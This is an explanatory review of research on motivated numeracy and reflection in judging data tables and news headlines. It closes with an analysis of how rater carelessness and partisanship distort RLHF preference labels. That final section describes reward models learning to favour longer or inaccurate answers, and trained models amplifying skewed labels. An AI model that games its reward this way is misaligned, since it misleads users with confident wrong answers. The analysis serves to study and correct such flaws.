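In his gun-control experiment, Kahan found a wider partisan gap among numerate people, a result he called motivated numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) made an early attempt to replicate it in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. Their participants also misread data to suit their politics, but the numerate ones were no more likely to do so. The sample had only 55 people, few of them conservative, though each solved several problems.

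Kahan objected by email to Ballarini and Sloman's claim that they had "failed to replicate" his result. He argued that their sample was too small and varied too little in politics and numeracy to test it. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a different phrase. Sloman at first made a similar concession, but then stood by the claim and said that they had found a systematic pattern in the opposite direction. The statistician Andrew Gelman published the emails on his blog as *Failure of failure to replicate* and sided with Kahan.

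Kahan's objection seems right. Extra problems give a better measure of each person, but the test compares numerate and less numerate people on both political sides, and with 55 participants some of those groups must have been tiny.

Ballarini and Sloman also had participants weigh competing interpretations of the data before answering. Numerate people were then more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation when it contradicted their beliefs. This fits Kahan's idea that skilled people stop reasoning early when they like the quick answer, but it also suggests that their skill helps them once they reason further.

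*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) used immigration instead of gun control. Its table showed whether a stricter entry policy had made recent immigrants more or less radical. Most participants were British, and the researchers measured their politics on two scales, hierarchy versus equality and individualism versus community. Politics affected how people read the immigration data, but the effect was not significantly larger among more numerate people (p = .72 on one scale and .87 on the other).

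The study had little chance of finding a difference. Connor and colleagues could afford only 746 of their planned 1,600 participants. Their numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it couldn't separate good reasoners from very good ones. People who scored above average read the table correctly 46% of the time, and those below average 40%, so both groups did worse than chance. Everyone had also spent ten minutes researching the topic online beforehand, which may have changed how they approached the table.

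### What counts as a successful repeat

Connor and colleagues say in their abstract that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, meaning that people's politics affected their answers. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list the same study as a failed replication, because they use the term only when the effect of politics grows with numeracy.

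Published counts of successes and failures therefore disagree. Connor and colleagues listed four successes: Kahan and Peters repeated their own result with 1,596 people, Nurse and Grant found it among 504 Australians reading data about climate change, and two other American teams reported it for guns and several other issues. Three years later, Stagnaro and colleagues counted six failures, three mixed results and only one independent success, the Australian study.

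They put a 2021 study by Persson and colleagues among the mixed results. The team had registered its plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) say that the study failed to support motivated numeracy. Three of those four researchers had worked on the 2021 study.

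Maguire and colleagues ran their own test with 1,500 Americans in the week before the 2020 presidential election. Each person read one table about a skin cream and another about COVID-19, with Kahan's numbers or multiples of them. The COVID-19 tables covered masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects and hydroxychloroquine, a drug Donald Trump had promoted. For example, the researchers expected Republicans to do better when the data made masks look harmful, and Democrats to do better when the data made them look useful.

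The 1,114 Democrats and Republicans showed no partisan difference in any version, but beliefs about the disease had a large effect. One table compared how common a dry cough was among patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu. When the data showed that it was more common with COVID-19, 84% of people answered correctly, but 91% answered incorrectly when the same numbers were switched to show the reverse.

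Maguire and colleagues conclude that people relied on their prior beliefs and didn't think hard enough. This explains the mistakes both parties made about coughs, but it doesn't explain the lack of a partisan gap. If Democrats and Republicans had relied on different beliefs about masks, their answers about masks should have differed.

The study is also a weak test of motivated numeracy. In the analysis of 880 people's answers to the political versions, numeracy didn't predict who read the table correctly. If the numeracy score didn't measure the skill needed to read the table, it can't show whether people used that skill selectively.

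### Five issues and a representative sample

Kahan and his colleagues had argued that attempts to repeat the experiment failed because they used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit. To answer this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people in January 2022, about twice as many as in the original experiment. They used AmeriSpeak, a survey panel that selects households at random to represent the American population, and first checked with one of the original experimenters that it was representative enough.

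Participants first gave their position on one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They then took a nine-question numeracy test and read a table comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that hadn't. The table used Kahan's numbers, and the correct answer varied at random.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, and the slope relating numeracy to correct answers was almost the same when the right answer suited their politics (0.111) as when it didn't (0.110). The interaction, which is the difference between the unrounded slopes, was 0.002 (p = .94).

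The result for gun control, the original topic, went against Kahan's prediction. The partisan gap was about 19 points among people in the lower half for numeracy and about 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, among those in the upper half. The difference between the halves could be chance, since the interaction for this topic wasn't statistically significant (p = .089) and only about 470 people would have seen each issue. Taxation was the only topic on which the gap seemed to widen with numeracy as Kahan had found, and that result wasn't significant either (p = .069).

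Stagnaro and colleagues also measured what people already believed about each policy's effects. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the data agreed with those beliefs, but accounting for the beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Numerate people relied on their prior beliefs no more than others did.

This is the best single test of motivated numeracy so far. Unlike Connor's and Maguire's tests, it used a numeracy score that clearly predicted success on the task. It supports the weaker claim about partisan motivation, that people's politics affect what they accept, but not the stronger one.

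### The opposite result for headlines

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Sultan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for news headlines. Congeniality affected the acceptance thresholds of people with high CRT scores more than those of people with low scores (interaction 0.16, 95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.24). They found no such interaction for truth sensitivity (0.04, interval −0.06 to 0.14).

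Based on the reported coefficients, the gap in thresholds between congenial and uncongenial headlines is about 0.21 for people one standard deviation below the average CRT score and 0.37 for people one standard deviation above it. The table shows how often each group would accept each kind of headline, calculated from the same coefficients. Here "congenial" and "uncongenial" mean one standard deviation above and below average congeniality.

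| | Congenial, true | Uncongenial, true | Congenial, false | Uncongenial, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low CRT score | 73% | 64% | 39% | 33% |
| High CRT score | 80% | 66% | 23% | 15% |

Pennycook and Rand found that reflective people believe far fewer false headlines on both sides than less reflective people do. Reflective people show more partisan bias mainly on true headlines. They accept more of the true headlines that suit them (80% against 73%), but barely more of those that don't (66% against 64%). If the test has equal numbers of each kind of headline, about 62% of reflective people's errors favour their own side, compared with 56% of less reflective people's, although reflective people make fewer such errors in total.

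This looks like a mild version of Kahan's result, in which numeracy did little to help people reach correct answers they disliked. But Kahan's theory doesn't explain why reflective people also reject so many more of the false headlines that suit them.

Sultan and colleagues call the interaction robust but small, and advise treating it with caution. They think it might be too small for earlier studies to have detected, but they don't think this explains why large, representative studies also missed it. They suspect researchers have been studying different things under similar names, since some measure numeracy and others measure education, intelligence or performance on the CRT.

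### Could both results be right?

Low statistical power (a low chance of detecting a real effect) could explain more of the conflict than Sultan and colleagues allow. We can compare the meta-analysis with Kahan's experiment by calculating how much more often people are right when they like the right answer. In the meta-analysis, the table's figures put this gap at about 8 percentage points for low CRT scorers and 11 for high scorers, so it widens by 3 or 4 points. In Kahan's experiment, it widened by 20 points between people with low and high numeracy, with a margin of error of 16.

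Even the study by Stagnaro and colleagues was too small to detect a change of 3 or 4 points in the partisan gap. Each of its 2,355 participants answered one question. We roughly calculate a margin of error of about 8 points for the difference in the gap between people one standard deviation below and above average numeracy. A study with one question per person would need about 25,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 3.5 points. The meta-analysis could detect it because its more than 11,000 participants each judged about 22 headlines.

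A true change of 4 to 8 points would be barely compatible with Kahan's estimate and with that of Stagnaro and colleagues, and close to the figure for headlines. The original experiment would then have greatly overestimated a real effect. This is common with small samples, where a small effect reaches statistical significance only when chance exaggerates it. But the true change for tables could also be zero, and the result for headlines could have a separate cause.

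Other differences between the studies seem less important. The choice of skill test probably explains little, because Kahan's numeracy test contained the original CRT problems. The sample can't be the main reason either, since Stagnaro and colleagues used the kind of panel that Kahan's team had asked for. The task may matter more, because anyone can work out the answer from the numbers in the tables, whereas people reading headlines have to judge plausibility and can draw on anything they know about politics.

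The experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues also came nine years after Kahan's. Kahan had suggested that reflective people were better at noticing which side evidence helped. By 2022, perhaps almost everyone could tell which side a table about gun laws favoured. That would fit the wide gap among less numerate people on gun control, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### Policy news and sensational news

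*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation*, a preprint, proposes that the type of news matters. Studies that found better judgement among reflective people have mostly used soft news (sensational or human-interest stories), such as the false headline that Hillary Clinton was drunk on election night. Studies that found more bias among reflective people grew out of research on how people argue about hard news, which concerns policy.

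To test this, the researchers pooled data from existing misinformation studies and had independent raters score each news item from hard to soft. They then ran one experiment in the United States and one in Greece, in which people judged either hard or soft political news. In the pooled data and both experiments, reflective people showed more political bias than others when judging hard news, but not soft news. They also showed better truth sensitivity for both types of news in the pooled data, but not consistently in the experiments.

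This could explain why Pennycook and Rand found little sign of motivated reflection while the meta-analysis, which covers a wider range of headlines, found some. Readers of either party can easily dismiss a story about a drunken candidate. A skilled reader can find more to dispute in a claim about the effects of a tax cut, and may need some political knowledge to see which side it helps. However, the pooled data may share some experiments with the meta-analysis, so the two new experiments are more independent evidence.

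The distinction doesn't explain the conflict over the tables. Stagnaro and colleagues used five issues, all about policy, and the partisan gap didn't widen with numeracy. If hard news is enough to make skilled people more partisan, the gap should have widened.

Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, also found little support for motivated reflection on political topics. They had 504 people in Britain each rate about ten news messages, and measured participants' cognitive reflection and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Participants showed motivated reasoning on both political and non-political topics, but its links with both measures were probably small. On political topics, reflection was more likely to go with less motivated reasoning than with more. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

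This is weak evidence against motivated reflection, because a small positive link is still possible even if a negative one is more likely. But Borghi and colleagues measured reflection as well as numeracy, so the failures to find motivated reflection aren't limited to tests of numeracy.

### Difficult questions in three European countries

A larger European study, *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), gave a 16-question news quiz to 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. It covered immigration, climate change, inequality and science, which here included public health and conspiracy theories. People answered true or false, or chose between two ways of completing a sentence, and could earn money for correct answers. The questions were hard for almost everyone, and the average score was 50.5%, about what guessing would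 give.

The researchers grouped people by their views on each topic, not by party. They measured cognitive ability by level of education and by a visual pattern test often used to measure intelligence. Education and skill with visual patterns may both help people catch mistakes, but neither is the same as cognitive reflection.

People were 18 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their views. This gap barely changed with scores on the 12-point pattern test. Each extra point on the test went with about one more percentage point of correct answers, whether or not the right answer suited people's views. The published estimates imply that someone scoring six points higher would have a gap between about 2 percentage points narrower and 3 wider. That range easily rules out an effect as large as Kahan's, but not one as small as the meta-analysis found. Across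 all topics, the gap was slightly narrower among more educated people, though this could be chance.

The science questions were an exception. More educated people were hardly any better at answering them, and they showed a wider gap between answers that suited their views and answers that didn't. Everyone then retook the quiz with a hint for each question, and each hint had a 75% chance of being right. On science questions, people with higher test scores were more reluctant to give up an answer that suited their views when the hint contradicted it. In another version of the paper, Kartal, Cefala and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that greater ability sometimes increases motivated decisions.

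The researchers' mathematical model suggests a reason. It assumes that people value being right more when they like the right answer, and that able people need less effort to be accurate. Able people should therefore put more effort into finding the truth and rely less on what they would like to be true, which narrows the gap. But this assumes that they don't hold stronger views than others. If they do, the gap can widen instead, and in the study, more educated people did hold stronger views on science.

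### Why reflective people might look more partisan

Strength of opinion could also explain the result for headlines. Sultan and colleagues classified everyone as a Democrat or a Republican, without distinguishing strong supporters from weak ones. If people with high CRT scores tend to have stronger political views, they would show more partisan bias even if they never used their reasoning skill to defend those views.

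Reflective people might also start with more partisan expectations, perhaps because they follow politics more closely. By the earlier formula for an honest reader's best threshold and the meta-analysis's figures, a low CRT scorer would use that group's average thresholds if she expected 54% of congenial headlines and 49% of uncongenial ones to be true. A high scorer would have to expect 52% and 39% to use her own group's averages.

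High scorers learn more from the headlines themselves, so the gap in expectations would have to be nearly three times as wide for them, at about 13 or 14 percentage points instead of 5. If both groups started with the same expectations, honest high scorers would show less partisan bias than low scorers.

Prior knowledge can still explain the interaction if reflective partisans do differ that much in what they expect. Researchers could check this in a survey by asking people, before they see any headlines, how many of each party's claims they think will be true. If high scorers' expectations were no further apart than low scorers', that would be evidence for motivated reflection.

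Experiments that randomly assign people to teams could also help. If the gap between teams widened as CRT scores rose, long-held opinions and years of reading different news could not be the reason.

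## Whether reflecting more improves judgement

The link between CRT scores and truth sensitivity doesn't prove that thinking more would improve judgement, because high scorers may also be cleverer, better with numbers or better informed. To test whether thinking itself helps, researchers have to change how much people think, for example by hurrying or distracting them, and compare their answers.

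### What else the CRT may measure

To solve the bat-and-ball problem, a person who first thinks of 10 cents has to suspect that this is wrong and then work out the right answer. The first step takes reflection and the second takes ability, but the test score doesn't separate them. Many people think of the correct answer straight away, so they have no wrong answer to catch, while others reflect and still fail. Some researchers have analysed the test statistically and concluded that it probably measures general cognitive ability.

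Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) measured numeracy in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* with six problems, three of them from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), much as Kahan had done. Findings about "numerate" and "reflective" people may therefore rest partly on the same questions.

One way to separate reflection from skill with numbers is to use problems that need little arithmetic. Sultan and colleagues used four of these in their 2022 experiment, and truth sensitivity was still 0.30 higher for people who scored one standard deviation above average than for people who scored one standard deviation below. Skill with numbers is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. A stricter way is to measure that skill separately and control for it. The Argentine study of politicians' statements did this, which may be one reason it found almost no link between reflection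 and judgement.

Knowledge of the news is harder to rule out. Sultan and colleagues asked people whether they recognised each headline and allowed for this, so high scorers weren't better just because they had seen more of the headlines. But someone who follows politics closely may know that a senator would never say a certain thing, even if she has never seen the headline claiming he did.

By some estimates, between 44% and 51% of participants have seen the CRT before, and they score higher than newcomers. This prior exposure seems to matter less than one might expect, because the test's correlations with other measures persist when people take it repeatedly.

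### Answering twice

In *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), Bago, Rand and Pennycook had people judge each headline twice. People first answered within seven seconds while doing a memory task. They could then change their answer, with no time limit and nothing to remember. A separate group answered only once, without any restrictions.

People believed more false headlines in their hurried first answers than in their final answers, but belief in true headlines didn't show this difference. The final answers were more accurate both for headlines that suited people's politics and for those that didn't, and the partisan gap in belief stayed the same.

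The separate group matters because people who get a second chance may assume their first answer was wrong and change it for that reason. People in the separate group answered only once, so they had no such hint, and they also believed fewer false headlines than people did in their hurried first answers. The experiment can't show whether the deadline or the memory task led people to believe more false headlines, since they faced both together.

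If people reject more false headlines and accept as many true ones as before, both their truth sensitivity (d′) and their acceptance threshold (c) rise. Suppose someone accepts 60% of true headlines throughout, and thinking reduces the share of false ones she accepts from 40% to 30%. Her d′ rises from 0.51 to 0.78, and her c rises from 0 to 0.14.

The result is evidence against motivated reflection, which predicts that more thought widens the gap. "Lazy, not biased" suggests that thinking helps people override partisan ideas about what is plausible, which would narrow the gap, but the result doesn't support that either.

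The same researchers, Bago, Rand and Pennycook, are more cautious about conspiracy theories. In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, they warn that earlier experiments may have lacked suitable control groups, or that participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. They also cite evidence that analytic thinking makes people fit new information more closely to what they already believe, which helps only if those beliefs are true.

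### A time limit on its own

Sultan and colleagues tested time pressure without a memory task. They gave 378 Americans six seconds to judge each headline and let another 382 take as long as they liked. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, and small mismatches between columns come from rounding.

| | No limit | Six seconds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.7% | 69.6% | −3.1 points |
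| Truth sensitivity | 1.44 | 1.17 | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.18) |
| Tendency to answer "true" | −0.39 | −0.34 | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Effect of congeniality on answering "true" | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) |
| Effect of CRT score on truth sensitivity | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.04 (−0.19 to 0.11) |

The time limit made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, by almost as much as the difference between high and low CRT scorers. Unlike in Bago's experiment, they made more mistakes about true headlines as well as false ones, so they didn't clearly become more or less inclined to call headlines true overall. Partisan bias was the same with and without the limit.

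The six-second limit was fairly mild. In a pilot study without a limit, people took a median of 6.9 seconds, so many answers in the main experiment would have taken less than six seconds anyway. A tighter limit might have done more harm.

The last row of the table is some evidence against the reflection view. If high scorers judge headlines better because they stop and check, they should lose much of their advantage when they have no time to check. They kept nearly all of it, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from knowledge or from better first impressions. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true loss could be more than half of the advantage.

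One result fits motivated reflection. Without a time limit, high scorers showed somewhat more partisan bias than low scorers (interaction 0.11, interval 0.01 to 0.22), but under time pressure this pattern was not detectable. Reflective partisans might need time to find reasons for what they want to believe. But the difference between the two conditions could easily be chance (−0.10, interval −0.24 to 0.05), so the result justifies a larger experiment but is only weak evidence for motivated reflection.

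Another unexpected finding was that the tendency to believe recognised headlines was slightly weaker under time pressure. If familiarity were simply a shortcut for people who don't stop to think, hurrying them should have strengthened that tendency.

### A memory task on its own

In their 2026 study, Puebla and colleagues did the reverse and used a memory task without a time limit. They recruited 634 people, nearly all students, at five Chilean universities. Each participant judged 32 headlines about COVID-19. For half of the headlines, participants had to keep a five-digit number in mind while judging, and for the other half they repeated the number before the headline appeared.

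Having to remember a number while judging headlines made almost no difference. People accepted 9.2% of false headlines with this memory task and 8.4% without it. Their truth sensitivity was 2.76 with the task and 2.78 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Despite this result, thinking may still help people judge health claims. The participants got about nine in ten headlines right, so they may not have needed to think hard. One false claim, for example, was that vaccines cause infertility, and many people must already have heard that this was wrong by late 2023, when the researchers collected the data. Participants also took longer over each headline when they had a number to remember (8.7 seconds, compared with 8.0), so they may have made up for the distraction by slowing down. Bago's participants couldn't do that because they had a deadline.

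Puebla and colleagues didn't sort the headlines by whether they suited participants' views, so their experiment can't show whether distraction affects partisan bias.

### Effort that people choose to make

*Motivated Reasoning and Cognitive Effort in Political News Information Processing*, a doctoral dissertation (Talbert, 2026), measured effort instead of restricting it. In two studies with 88 and 591 participants, people judged news stories about federal agencies, public schools and the mainstream media. Talbert recorded how long they took and asked how hard they had thought. Neither measure was related to how well they told true stories from false ones.

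This is compatible with the results of the experiments with time limits. People take longest over stories they find difficult, and can answer at once when they know the answer. Slow answers may therefore be no more accurate than quick ones, even if people would have judged the difficult stories less accurately in a hurry. Only an experiment that assigns people to think more or less can separate the effect of thinking longer from the effect of difficulty.

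Talbert's other main finding is that people put less effort into stories that went against their politics. This is a problem for the motivational view, because Kahan's explanation of the gun-control experiment requires partisans to examine unwelcome evidence more closely. People may have dismissed unwelcome stories quickly because the stories seemed implausible or because they didn't want to engage with them, and effort alone doesn't show which.

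### Reminders about accuracy

Other experiments encourage thought by reminding people about accuracy before they share news. These experiments mostly measure what people are willing to share, so they can't show that a reminder changes what anyone believes.

Better judgement of headlines does not always improve what people share. Ross and colleagues asked one group whether headlines were accurate and another whether they would share them. Among the Trump supporters they recruited on Mechanical Turk, those with higher CRT scores were better at telling true pro-Democratic headlines from false ones (a correlation of .32). In the sharing group, however, those with higher scores were less willing to share both false headlines (−.48) and true ones (−.47), so they did not favour true headlines over false ones any more than those with lower scores did.

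In 2021, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues found a 51% drop in sharing among people who rated every headline first. Social media companies are unlikely to ask this of their users. In the more practical version, people rate only one headline, usually one unrelated to politics.

The single-headline reminder has a much smaller effect. In 2021, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tried to replicate an experiment in which Pennycook's team had tested the reminder on COVID-19 news. They found no effect among their first 701 participants. After recruiting 882 more, they found a small improvement in how well people's sharing separated true headlines from false ones. Pennycook and Rand later pooled 20 of their own group's experiments on accuracy reminders, with nearly 27,000 participants, and estimated that the reminders reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10%.

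The two camps also disagreed about whether reminders work on conservatives. In 2024, researchers from both camps published a joint analysis of 21 experiments. They analyzed the data in 70 different ways to see how much their choices affected the results. Reminders improved the quality of what Republicans or conservatives were willing to share in all 70 versions. In half of them, the improvement was significantly larger among Democrats or liberals. Reminders therefore seem to help both conservatives and liberals a little, and possibly help liberals more.

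### Making the evidence easier to read

If people rely on their politics when evidence is hard to interpret, clearer evidence should reduce bias. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this in Britain with a version of Kahan's table problem. The table compared German towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms with towns that hadn't, and participants had to say whether relaxing the rules had increased or reduced support for Islamic extremism. Other participants worked on the problem about skin cream instead.

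Everyone tried the problem and later saw it again with help. In the first experiment, with 974 people, the researchers gave them a text that worked through the calculation. In the second, with 1,004 people, the researchers printed the percentages in the table. They measured ideology on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers respect for authority, conservatism and attachment to tradition, and compared people who scored well above average with people who scored well below.

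The next table shows the share of correct answers to the prayer-room problem, on the assumption that high scorers would welcome evidence that relaxed rules increased extremism and low scorers would welcome evidence that they reduced it. The figures for the second attempt with the written explanation are calculated from the published averages for both attempts. The last two rows come from treating "extremism increased" as a claim to accept or reject, as with Kahan's gun data, so they describe groups rather than individuals.

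| | Before explanation | After explanation | Before percentages | After percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, welcome answer | 54% | 56% | 64% | 64% |
| High scorers, unwelcome answer | 31% | 47% | 31% | 62% |
| Low scorers, welcome answer | 71% | 75% | 66% | 87% |
| Low scorers, unwelcome answer | 52% | 61% | 47% | 74% |
| Partisan bias | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Truth sensitivity (d′) | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 1.21 |

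Printing the percentages doubled the share of high scorers who accepted an answer they presumably disliked, but made no difference when they liked the answer. The written explanation contained the same percentages, but participants had to read through the sums to find them, and Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many didn't bother. They conclude that the explanation reduced bias only slightly.

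The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of help is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Each group in the table had only about 40 people, so the figures for partisan bias could be wrong by about 0.4 in either direction. Also, nobody saw the problem twice without help, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

Gustafsson and colleagues also describe earlier attempts with mixed results. Baker and colleagues chose numbers that made the right answer more obvious, and people solved more problems but remained nearly as biased. Participants still had to realise that they should compare proportions. Dieckmann and colleagues had more success with forecasts of how many sexual assaults a gun law would prevent. When the forecasts gave only a range, people tended to think that the end that suited their views was more likely. This tendency was much weaker when a graph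 showed that the middle was most likely.

Yu and Opfer replaced the table with two lines of equal length, each shaded green and red to show the proportions. With the lines, 56% of people got the problem right, compared with 43% with the table. People who saw the lines first also did better on the table afterwards (50%). But the lines helped no more with the gun control problem than with the skin cream one, and there was no sign that they reduced political bias. The study was a poor test of that, because participants' politics were only weakly related to their views on gun control (a correlation of .24).

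### Better judgement with the same bias

Experiments that vary how long people can think about headlines fairly consistently find that more time makes people better at telling true claims from false ones and leaves partisan bias about the same. Apart from the uncertain result for high CRT scorers, there is no sign of the increase in partisan bias that motivated reflection predicts.

Reflecting more may still reduce partisan bias modestly. Sultan and colleagues found higher truth sensitivity without a time limit. By the earlier formula for an honest reader's best threshold, this should have made partisan bias about 19% smaller, if people's expectations about each party's headlines stayed the same. The credible interval allows for a difference of almost 40% in either direction, so the experiment was too small to detect a reduction of that size.

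The table problems suggest that bias can fall further when evidence becomes much clearer. This fits the view that partisans rely on prior beliefs when they can't interpret the evidence, but it also fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as long as they can justify it. Printed percentages also save people effort instead of making them think more. Taking longer over an ordinary headline doesn't give a reader any new evidence, and if she can only compare the headline with what she already believes, she has little reason to become less partisan.

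## How the two kinds of error enter preference labels

Developers usually train a model on raters' choices with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many of these choices, called preference labels, so that it gives high scores to the kinds of output raters prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well. Using a reward model is much cheaper than paying people to judge every output, but the reward model learns only from the labels.

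### The Bradley–Terry formula

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the chance that a rater will choose output A over output B:

chance of choosing A = σ(score of A − score of B)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50%, σ(0.5) is 62% and σ(−0.5) is 38%. Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, so if raters choose A over B 62% of the time, A should score 0.5 points higher. In practice, few raters see the same pair, so the reward model has to learn from features that many outputs share, such as length or tone.

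The formula allows for mistakes, since the better output sometimes loses. But as *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) points out, it allows only for independent random noise, and not for raters who want different things or for influences that the data don't record. A longer version of the formula makes room for these:

chance of choosing the accurate answer = σ(kΔ + g)

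Here Δ is the real difference in quality between the two answers, and k is how careful the rater is. The term g, which the standard formula leaves out, is any influence on the rater's choice unrelated to quality. It is positive when it favours the accurate answer and negative when it favours the other. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, call k the rationality parameter and note that developers usually give it one fixed value for all raters and comparisons.

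Care plays roughly the same role here as truth sensitivity does in judgments of headlines. Partisan bias corresponds to a g that is positive for one party's supporters and negative for the other's. As with headlines, this bias could come from what a rater wants to be true or from what she has read before.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks about the effects of a tax cut and gets two answers. One is accurate and suits one party, and the other is less accurate and suits the opposing party. The real difference in quality is 0.5. A careful, even-handed rater (k = 1, g = 0) chooses the accurate answer 62% of the time.

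The table compares her with other invented raters, and its last column shows what happens after training. Developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Under this penalty, ideal training multiplies the model's original odds of producing one answer rather than the other by e^(score difference / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). The table assumes that λ is 0.1 and that the model originally gave each answer equally often.

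| Raters | Labels favouring the accurate answer | Learned score difference | Trained model gives the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and even-handed | 62% | 0.50 | 99% |
| Careless (k = 0.5) | 56% | 0.25 | 92% |
| Partisan (g = ±1), evenly split | 60% | 0.40 | 98% |
| Partisan, 70% dislike the accurate answer | 51% | 0.04 | 59% |
| Partisan, 80% dislike the accurate answer | 47% | −0.14 | 20% |
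| All favour a longer but wrong answer (g = −1) | 38% | −0.50 | 1% |

Careless raters weaken the learned preference but don't reverse it. The developer can compensate by collecting more labels, about four times as many to be equally confident that the accurate answer is chosen more often.

Partisan raters who like the accurate answer choose it 82% of the time, and those who dislike it choose it 38% of the time. An evenly split pool therefore chooses it 60% of the time, nearly as often as the even-handed raters do. Once about 72% of the pool dislikes the accurate answer, most labels favor the inaccurate one. Raters in a pool where 80% dislike the accurate answer are no more partisan or careless than those in the evenly split pool, but the model trained on their labels usually gives the wrong answer.

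Training can greatly exaggerate small differences in the labels. Raters in the 80/20 pool choose the accurate answer only four points less often than those in the 70/30 pool, but the trained model gives it 20% of the time instead of 59%. The size of this effect depends on the penalty, λ. If λ were 1 instead of 0.1, the model trained on the 80/20 pool would give the accurate answer 47% of the time, as often as the raters chose it.

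Horter and colleagues saw a similar exaggeration in a real model. They took questions that tempt people into well-known reasoning errors and simulated raters who preferred the tempting answer three times out of four. Training on these labels, with k fixed in the usual way, cut the share of questions the model answered correctly from 42% to less than 2%, even though a quarter of the labels favoured the right answer. Because the raters were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often people make such errors.

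### Why carelessness is more than noise

Unlike the careless raters in the table, real people probably favor certain kinds of answers when they stop paying attention. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that raters who are tired or don't care about the task may fall back on the rule that "longer is better". The reward model then gives high scores to long outputs, and the language model learns to write them.

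A rater can see at once which answer is longer, but she may have to check several claims to find out which is accurate. If she doesn't check them, she is likely to judge by what she can see, and so are other raters in a hurry. Similarly, people who get Frederick's bat-and-ball problem wrong tend to make the same mistake and say 10 cents.

Too little reflection can therefore lower k and add a g that is the same for everyone. In the last row of the table, all the raters favour the longer answer, and only 38% of their labels are right. Recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would make no difference, because the shortcut of favouring the longer answer is unrelated to party. If only half the raters took this shortcut and the rest were careful, the labels would split evenly and the reward model would learn no preference.

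Collecting more labels doesn't reduce an error that raters share, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show with a formula. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose chance of choosing an answer has shifted by δ, the pooled chance shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. In the example, the shortcut lowers the chance of a correct choice by about 24 points, so the pooled chance falls by about 12 points if half the raters use it.

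The causes of carelessness may also affect many raters at once. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists lack of interest, fading attention and limited time among the reasons that raters make mistakes. People who work for the same company often have the same deadlines and pay. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who are mainly concerned with raters distressed by disturbing material, calculate that with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, the labels would be only about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. Shared conditions could therefore make an estimate less certain as well as shift it. But the correlation is an assumption, and they present their account as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

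### When partisan errors cancel

Random errors average out and shared errors don't. Partisan errors can go either way. They can cancel well enough for the accurate answer to win, but that is only guaranteed under certain conditions:

- Both sides supply about the same number of labels on the topic. A balanced list of raters isn't enough if one side does more of the work or picks most of the political prompts.
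- The pull is equally strong on both sides. If half of the raters have a g of −2 and the other half a g of +0.5, the accurate answer gets only 46% of the labels.
- Raters take some care. If k is 0, opposite pulls leave an even split.
- The direction of the pull has nothing to do with what the reward model can see in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion.

Even when all of these hold, partisanship weakens the learned preference. With a g of ±3, an evenly split pool would choose the accurate answer only 52% of the time.

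Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on raters it can't tell apart ranks outputs by their average chance of beating another output, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking matches the raters' average opinion if their differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every output. Partisanship doesn't meet that condition, because a rater's politics may strongly affect how she judges an answer about abortion but not how she judges a recipe.

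A preference label also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, with raters who mostly come from high-income families. These raters would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though the information matters a lot to the minority who need it. The raters haven't made a mistake, but a reward model fitted to such labels can't distinguish a majority that is right from one that is partisan or just has different needs.

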